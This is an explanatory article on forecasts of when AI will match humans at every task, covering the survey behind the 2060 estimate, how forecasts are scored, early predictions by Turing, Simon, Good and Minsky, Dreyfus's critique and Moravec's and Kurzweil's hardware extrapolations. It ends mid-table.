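# When AI might outperform humans at every task: the 2060 estimate and the record of AI forecasts

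## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could outperform humans at every task by 2060 comes from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, and its partners. The figure is the respondents' combined opinion, not a calculation by the institute.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported that these researchers, taken together, gave the event a 50% chance of happening within 45 years. Counted from 2016, that period ends in 2061. News reports rounded the date to 2060. The Indian newspaper Business Standard, for example, ran its version of an agency story under the headline *Artificial intelligence may outperform humans in all aspects by 2060*, which leaves out the 50% probability.

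### The event

The 2016 questionnaire described the event in two ways. Most respondents read about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group read about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. HLMI concerns tasks, such as taking a patient's blood pressure, while FAOL concerns occupations, such as nursing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the survey, points out that an occupation is naturally either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so the arrival of HLMI should mean that FAOL has arrived or is close. Yet in every survey, respondents have placed FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

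Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, and each forecaster chooses the threshold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored from 0% to 100% across ten equally weighted abilities. An AI that outperformed people at four-fifths of paid work would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but fall well short of HLMI.

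It also matters which humans AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person in that sample on every mental faculty and still do worse than a working surgeon or translator at their job. It would then fall short of HLMI, which requires machines to outperform the workers.

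Folding laundry is paid work, so an AI that could not run a machine to fold shirts better and more cheaply than a shop assistant would fall short of HLMI, whatever its mental abilities. It could still score 100% on the measure used by Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework is similar. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, the framework holds that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the framework gives no reason for this, that physical tasks look no harder to specify than mental ones, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgment. The choice affects forecasts, because a forecaster who expects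 robots to lag behind software will give a later year for HLMI than for an AGI that needs no body.

Cost matters in a similar way. Suppose a machine operated more safely than any surgeon but cost ten times as much per operation. Surgery would still prevent both HLMI and FAOL from being reached, since both definitions require machines to work "more cheaply" than humans. A forecast of HLMI is therefore partly a forecast of what chips, electricity and robots will cost. Surgery would not rule out AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and OpenAI's definition does not mention price.

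HLMI and FAOL both depend on what machines could do, whether or not people use them. If a truck could drive itself more safely and cheaply than any human driver but every country banned it, truck driving would still count as automated. The instructions in the 2023 questionnaire were to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to set aside work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents still read the FAOL question as one about adoption.

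Other forecasts do require AI to be in use. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest on long-term dangers. The tournament's follow-up survey defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of the output of the highest earlier year. AI could not raise output that much without being used outside the laboratory.

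The forecasts from that tournament depended heavily on the definition used. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the forecasts of superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070. They gave a 13% chance by the same year to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that changes the world as deeply. But their median forecast for an "advanced AI" that only had to pass four set tests was 2060, the same year that headlines about the Oxford survey gave for a much harder event.

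### Reading a forecast as a curve

A forecaster who is unsure of the date can spread the chance over many years. The result is a cumulative probability curve, which gives for each future year the probability that the event has happened by then. Here are some points from an invented one:

| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% |
| 2035 | 10% |
| 2045 | 25% |
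| 2060 | 50% |
| 2080 | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, here 2060. The 10% year is 2035, which might matter more than the median to someone who needs to prepare for an early arrival. The curve can never fall, and it need not reach 100%. This forecaster leaves a 20% chance that the event comes after 2100 or never.

The chance that the event happens within a given period is the curve's value at the end of the period minus its value at the start. If the curve is at 48.6% at the end of 2059 and 50% at the end of 2060, the chance that the event happens during 2060 is 1.4%. So a forecaster who gives "50% by 2060" thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by the end of 2060, but very unlikely to happen in that particular year.

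Readers soon lost this distinction. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a blog post from Utrecht University, took the survey as a prediction that AI would outdo people at everything "around 2060", and objected that some tasks would surely remain. But the surveyed researchers, as a group, had given a 50% chance that this would happen later or never.

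The median also differs from the most likely year. If the invented curve climbs fastest around 2050, 2050 is the most likely year, a decade before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ran into confusion between the two with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Seven months after publication, they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later.

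Real forecasts are often skewed the same way, with a long tail of late dates. In February 2025, the 1,499 people forecasting on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, together gave a 25% chance that it would happen by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Going from 25% to 50% takes three and a half years, while going from 50% to 75% takes eight.

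In a survey, each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves into a forecast for the whole group. Both steps call for judgment. The Oxford team averaged the individual curves, which can produce a number that nobody believes. If one researcher gives 90% by 2060 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%.

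### Scoring

The simplest way to check a dated prediction is to wait for the date and mark it right or wrong. This requires a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened. For the prediction that trucks with nobody on board will carry freight between Hamburg and Munich before January 1, 2030, the rule must cover whether one trip counts and whether an operator may steer from an office.

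In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters had often been too vague for anyone to judge their accuracy, and when they had been precise, the facts needed to judge them could be hard to find.

HLMI has this problem as well, because its definition doesn't specify the tasks or who would judge them. The XPT tried two solutions. For "advanced AI" it set four tests: a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, questions from many fields, programming problems like those in job interviews, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. For AGI it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. The four tests are easy to apply, but a system could pass them and still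 be unable to do kitchen work. Relying on Bostrom's judgment stays closer to what people mean by AGI, but the result then depends on one man's opinion.

Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also loses information. An event that happens a week late counts the same as one that never happens, and a forecaster who was certain gets the same mark as one who was barely persuaded. Probabilities have to be checked differently, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so a single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong.

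A checker can collect many such forecasts and compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if the two match. Suppose she gives 70% to each of 40 independent events. If she is well calibrated, about 28 of them should happen. Luck will typically move the count by about three in either direction (the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 2.9), so a count of 26 would be consistent with good calibration, but a count of 15 would be strong evidence against it.

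Good calibration can be cheap, though. Where half of all the events in question happen, a person who answers "50%" every time has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also gives credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The checker averages this over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose someone gave the driverless trucks an 80% chance. If the trucks run in time, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they do not, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A person who said 50% gets 0.25 either way, and a person who was certain and wrong gets 1, the worst possible score.

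Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. More generally, if someone believes the probability is q and states p, their expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest when p equals q.

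### Testing a forecast for 2060 before 2060

Neither measure is much use on HLMI itself. It can arrive only once, so there are no frequencies to compare. A forecast that gives it a 50% chance by 2060 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it has arrived by then.

The early part of a forecast curve can be checked sooner, but it is a weak test. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by 2025. It did not arrive, so their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. A curve with 30% by 2025 would have scored 0.09, which is worse, but the outcome should not much surprise either forecaster, since one put the chance of no HLMI by then at 90% and the other at 70%. Someone who had found the two curves equally credible should now favor the first by 9 to 7, or about 56% to 44%.

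That leaves indirect evidence from shorter forecasts by the same people or the same method. Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents about 32 milestones, which are single described tasks such as folding laundry. The respondents expected 20 of these within ten years, and Grace and colleagues present them as future evidence of how reliable individual experts are. A method can be tested in a similar way. An analyst who extends a trend in computing power to 2060 can also use data up to 2016 to make a forecast for 2026, then compare it with what happened.

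The organizers of the XPT have begun to check their forecasters in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. One aim of checking them was to see whether forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions held particular views about distant ones. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The experts' median year for "advanced AI" had been 2046 and the superforecasters' 2060, so this result gives little reason to prefer one date to the other. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons and renewable energy, not only AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at AI alone over 18 months and found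 that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. If that error carries over to longer periods, the superforecasters' 2060 estimate is too late.

Some near-term questions are better tests than others. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI before 2100 searched together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Another technique, reciprocal scoring, doesn't require waiting for the outcome. The XPT used it on long-run questions, rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. This encourages careful work, but it measures agreement, so forecasters can score well even when the whole group has the date wrong.

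It is uncertain how well skill at short-term forecasting carries over to other kinds of questions. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about AI researchers, who know the technology but, as far as anyone knows, are not unusually good at forecasting. The earlier survey paper gives two reasons for more optimism. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though no one can predict single breakthroughs, and the average of many people's guesses tends to beat the guess of one person picked at random.

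The milestones are an imperfect test of HLMI forecasts. The 32 milestones are not independent, because one surprise, such as a training method that works better than expected, can bring a dozen of them forward together. Most are also tasks that researchers expected AI to do early, whereas HLMI arrives only when AI can do the last task. A researcher could therefore predict essay writing and translation years too late and still predict the hardest task decades too early.

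## Predictions from 1950 to the 1970s

The early predictions about AI are easier to check than a forecast for 2060 because their deadlines have passed. Several are more cautious when read in full than their reputation suggests, and a journalist may have invented one of them. People still quote these predictions as proof that AI researchers promise too much.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. That is a modest standard for the machine, since an interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time.

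Turing thought the computer would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Home computers could store that much by 2000, but nobody knew how to write the program. No machine had passed the test by 2012. In 2014, the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a program had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its strange answers. A much firmer result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had interrogators spend five minutes with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The interrogators took the model for the person 73% of the time. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, or 14 years late if the 2014 contest counts.

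In the same passage, he also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no way to measure this, so the prediction has no clear date of success or failure.

### Four predictions for 1967

On November 14, 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

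1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

They had some grounds for confidence. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. Another program played decent checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music in the style of Palestrina.

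None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in 1960. IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction rather than within ten. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that this took vastly more powerful computers than those of 1957.

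The theorem is harder to date, because "important" and "discover" are matters of judgment. One early candidate came from a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM, which proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without drawing any extra lines. Pappus of Alexandria had published this proof around the year 300, although a reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice it. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines did not do so in that time.

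A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. But a person had posed the conjecture, so the program supplied only the proof. If the result must be undoubtedly important, the date would be in the 2020s.

The music prediction cannot be scored because Simon and Newell did not specify which critics had to approve or how many. The prediction about psychology was wrong, and most psychological theories still do not take that form.

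### From chess to everything

Simon also made a far larger claim in his talk, that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Many early researchers thought chess was a large step toward that goal. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a later account by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that the first generation believed whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. On that view, a chess champion would be most of the way to a general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

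Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from a 1965 book, but it dates from 1960, so the deadline was 1980, or 1985 if counted from the book. Machines could not do all human work by either date, and they still cannot as of December 2026.

The sentence is less extreme in context, where Simon distinguished what machines would be technically able to do from what it would make economic sense to have them do. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work on rough ground, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. (Comparative advantage means that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, so people could keep such jobs even if machines did everything better.) For this reason, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like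 HLMI. Simon's prediction is weaker, since his machines did not have to be cheaper than people. But machines in 1985 could not do every kind of work a person could, at any price. Simon was more accurate about the order in which work would be automated, since rough manual work has proved hard to automate, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, forecast something that went beyond human ability, and he revised his date repeatedly:

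- In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, provided that it came within a century at all.
- In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion.
- In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. By this he meant one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
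- In 1970 he gave the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his predicted date 16 years later. All his dates have passed without a machine that fits his definition. However, he was unusual in giving ranges and odds. His 1965 forecast allowed a chance of nearly one half that the machine would not come by 2000, so its failure counts less heavily against him than if he had predicted the machine with certainty.

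Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when no program could keep up an ordinary conversation. But his claim covered intellect rather than all work, and "few compartments" allowed for exceptions. A generous reader could say that it came true in the 2020s, about thirty years late.

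### The disputed quotation of 1970

A much more extreme prediction is also attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of educating itself.

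Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In a book published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up and that at the time he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorsed that range, so Minsky may have misremembered his views in 1970. By the spring of 1972, McCarthy, at least, was allowing for a wait of five hundred years.

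The article's quotation from Minsky is too doubtful to count as a forecast by him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 statement is better evidence of his optimism because it comes from his own book.

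### Dreyfus's criticism

The best-known critic of this optimism was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT. Dreyfus (1965) wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In the paper, he compared Simon's four predictions with the progress of the first eight years. He found that in each of game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, a dramatic early success was followed by large claims and then by unexpected difficulties.

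Dreyfus's clearest case was translation. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years. Dreyfus quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was close. The problems they had solved were the easy ones. Later writers called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy.

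Dreyfus blamed the difficulties on three things that people do and the programs of the time did not:

- People have a "fringe consciousness", a background awareness that draws a chess player to the part of the board that matters. Programs searched through possible moves, using rules of thumb to narrow the search.
- People can tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, where programs used trial and error.
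- People tolerate ambiguity and use context to settle what a sentence means, where programs had to list the possible meanings.

He concluded that digital computers could not perform some intelligent activities, which would require an entirely different kind of machine, more like the brain.

Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's diagnosis of the 1960s largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1966, the year after the paper appeared, an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government canceled the field's funding. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also credit Dreyfus with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off and that ambiguous language would be a serious obstacle.

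Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers was wrong. Armstrong and his co-authors note that Dreyfus failed to foresee that researchers would invent new methods, and that digital machines went on to beat every human at chess and to translate most texts intelligibly. Muehlhauser partly defends him, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. Today's neural networks run on digital computers but learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so they disprove his claim about digital computers in general but not the narrower claim about 1960s techniques.

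AI researchers responded to Dreyfus with hostility. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. More seriously, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. That was a fair criticism of Dreyfus's broad claim, and later events supported it.

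Papert also arranged a chess game in 1967 between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost. His opponents were delighted, because he had emphasized the ten-year-old's victory over the earlier program. Dreyfus protested that he had never said computers could not play chess, and his paper supports him. He had written that no program could *yet* play even amateur chess. The game did show that progress had not stalled as badly as he thought. But Simon and Newell had expected a program to be world champion by 1967, and the best program of the day was still at amateur level.

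One reader of the article by Armstrong and his co-authors argued that we can learn nothing from Dreyfus, because someone who always answers "never" will be right for as long as progress is slow, like a stopped clock. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus, unlike a stopped clock, had also explained why the programs would fail. Dreyfus's reasons were useful for judging the methods of 1965, but they offered no way to predict when better methods would appear.

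### What other computer scientists expected

Dreyfus was an outsider, but some people in computing had doubts too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

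Better evidence comes from a 1972 poll, the earliest known survey on the subject. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973), a leading AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level".

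Michie published the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give its five data points, which they label as percentages. The points add up to 62, however, so they are almost certainly numbers of people:

| Years until adult human level | Respondents | Share of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
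| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues published the same results as a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). Using that table, Muehlhauser gives 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty and 42% for more than fifty. The two versions differ by a person or two, and in both about seven in ten respondents chose fifty years or more.

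Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer of fifty years was longer than respondents gave in almost all later surveys up to 2015. It implied a date of 2022, which was either a few years too early or cannot yet be judged, depending on what counts as adult human intelligence, a term the poll did not define. Either way, the median was far closer than any prediction Simon, Good or Minsky had published.

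The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 had to round up or down. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. They had also seen sixteen years of slow progress since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, so we cannot infer from their answers what they would have said in 1960.

Even so, the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in early AI expected success within twenty years. Grace suggests that this impression arose partly because public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI papers contained no forecast. Doubters may have had less reason to publish one.

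### The Lighthill report

By the time Michie published the poll, British AI was in trouble. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, found that AI had fallen well short of what had been promised. One of his main arguments concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possibilities may succeed on a small problem but fails on a realistic one, because the number of possibilities multiplies so quickly with the size of the problem. Michie acknowledged the difficulty, and in his own article called it the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher. He and McCarthy argued against Lighthill in a televised BBC debate.

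According to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell around the same time, and some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from 1973.

Others disagree. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that the hope of practical applications kept overall funding up, and he called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The damage seems to have been severe in Britain and more limited elsewhere. Expectations changed more widely, and Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts spoke of anything like HLMI as possible in the next few decades.

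### Deadlines and outcomes

The table below shows the time from each prediction's deadline to the event, or to December 2026 if the event has not happened. These are famous predictions, not a representative sample, so an average error would mean little. Most of the single-task predictions that came true did so 25 to 30 years late. For the broader predictions, the error depends largely on whether the forecaster meant most intellectual work, all intellectual work, or all work of any kind.

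| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One task or field** | | | |
| Turing, 1950: a machine fools interrogators 30% of the time | About 2000 | Happened by 2025; disputed claim in 2014 | 25 years, or 14 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Computer beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer finds and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading | 29 years or more |
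| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed date | Cannot be measured |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Has not happened | 59 years so far |
| **All or most human work** | | | |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Has not happened | 41 to 46 years so far |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Has not happened | 26 years so far |
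| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Has not happened | 22 years so far from the latest date |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect beyond machines | About 1992 to 1997 | Arguably happened in the 2020s | About 30 years |
| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen in time | Not counted, as Minsky denied saying it |
| Median answer in the 1972 poll: adult human level | 2022 | Depends on the definition | A few years, or still open |

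## Hardware extrapolation and the first surveys, 1980 to 2013

Hans Moravec was one of the few researchers who still gave dates for human-level machines after 1973. As a student at Stanford University's AI laboratory in the 1970s, he worked on making a mobile robot see. The laboratory's computer took seconds to go through every point in one image and hours to match two views for depth. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, held that existing computers were powerful enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls arguing instead that humanlike performance needed about a million times more computing power.

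If he was right, anyone could estimate the date from the trend in computer prices. Moravec and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extended the price trend, and found the year when an affordable machine would match the brain.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

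1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying the two gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction.

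For the price, Moravec reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when the "brain" cost $1,000. In 1990, that sum bought a million instructions per second. The brain estimate is 100 million times higher, which is about 26.6 doublings. The year then depends on how fast computing per dollar doubles:

| Doubling time | Year in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions per second |
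|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2030 |
| 24 months | 2043 |

According to Moravec, computing power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He based his own estimate on a graph of 150 machines and expected the hardware to reach home computers before 2030.

Moravec's forecast is less sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power than to the assumed doubling time. If matching the brain takes 100 times more computing power than he thought, the forecast date moves by only ten years at an 18-month doubling time. A six-month error in the doubling time moves it by thirteen years.

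Kurzweil used a higher brain estimate and a steeper trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He also believed that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. His formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, is

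log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, the right-hand side is 6 × 4.505 − 11, or about 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second that year. Kurzweil had rounded his brain estimate down to the same number in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The appendix also gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that copies every neuron in detail. On his curve, that thousandfold increase delays the date only from 2023 to about 2032.

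He used the same kind of arithmetic to reach his best-known date, 2045, for the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second annually, his figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, the yearly addition would be a billion times larger. The date is therefore based on the amount of computing power and doesn't include a separate estimate of how long the programs would take to write.

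### How the hardware forecasts turned out

In 1988, Moravec expected that before 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, which was then his estimate of the human brain's computing power. He reported in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that several supercomputers had already passed that speed, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his own, much higher estimate by 2010, and they reached it in about 2012.

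The forecasts for personal computers diverged more. In 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that cost about $1,600, could do roughly 80 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second, or more than 600 trillion at the low precision that neural networks can tolerate. That is about 50 trillion to 400 trillion per $1,000, so hardware was either on track to reach Moravec's 100 trillion before 2030 or had already passed it. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was between 25 and 200 times too high, because prices did not keep falling ever faster, as his formula required.

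Even a perfect hardware forecast would not tell us when human-level AI will arrive, because researchers also have to develop the software. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain in detail, eventually with tiny robots in its blood vessels. Moravec thought that software would follow hardware. He pointed out that AI researchers had moved to ever cheaper machines from 1960 to 1990, so the computing power available to a typical program stayed at about a million instructions per second. When that power began to rise in the 1990s, programs started to read text and recognize speech.

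Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called this sort of reasoning "Moore's law hence AI", after the trend of shrinking transistors. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes money and work, from progress that needs new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. But an argument from hardware works only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

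Later events support Moravec more than that objection suggests. He wrote in 1998 that learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful, and that large central computers would train programs for smaller machines to run. Today's language models work this way. But he did not work out how much computing the training would take, which later compute-based forecasts try to estimate.

His dates for the finished machine moved repeatedly:

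| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1 trillion | Millions of linked microprocessors, in a crash program | 10 years |
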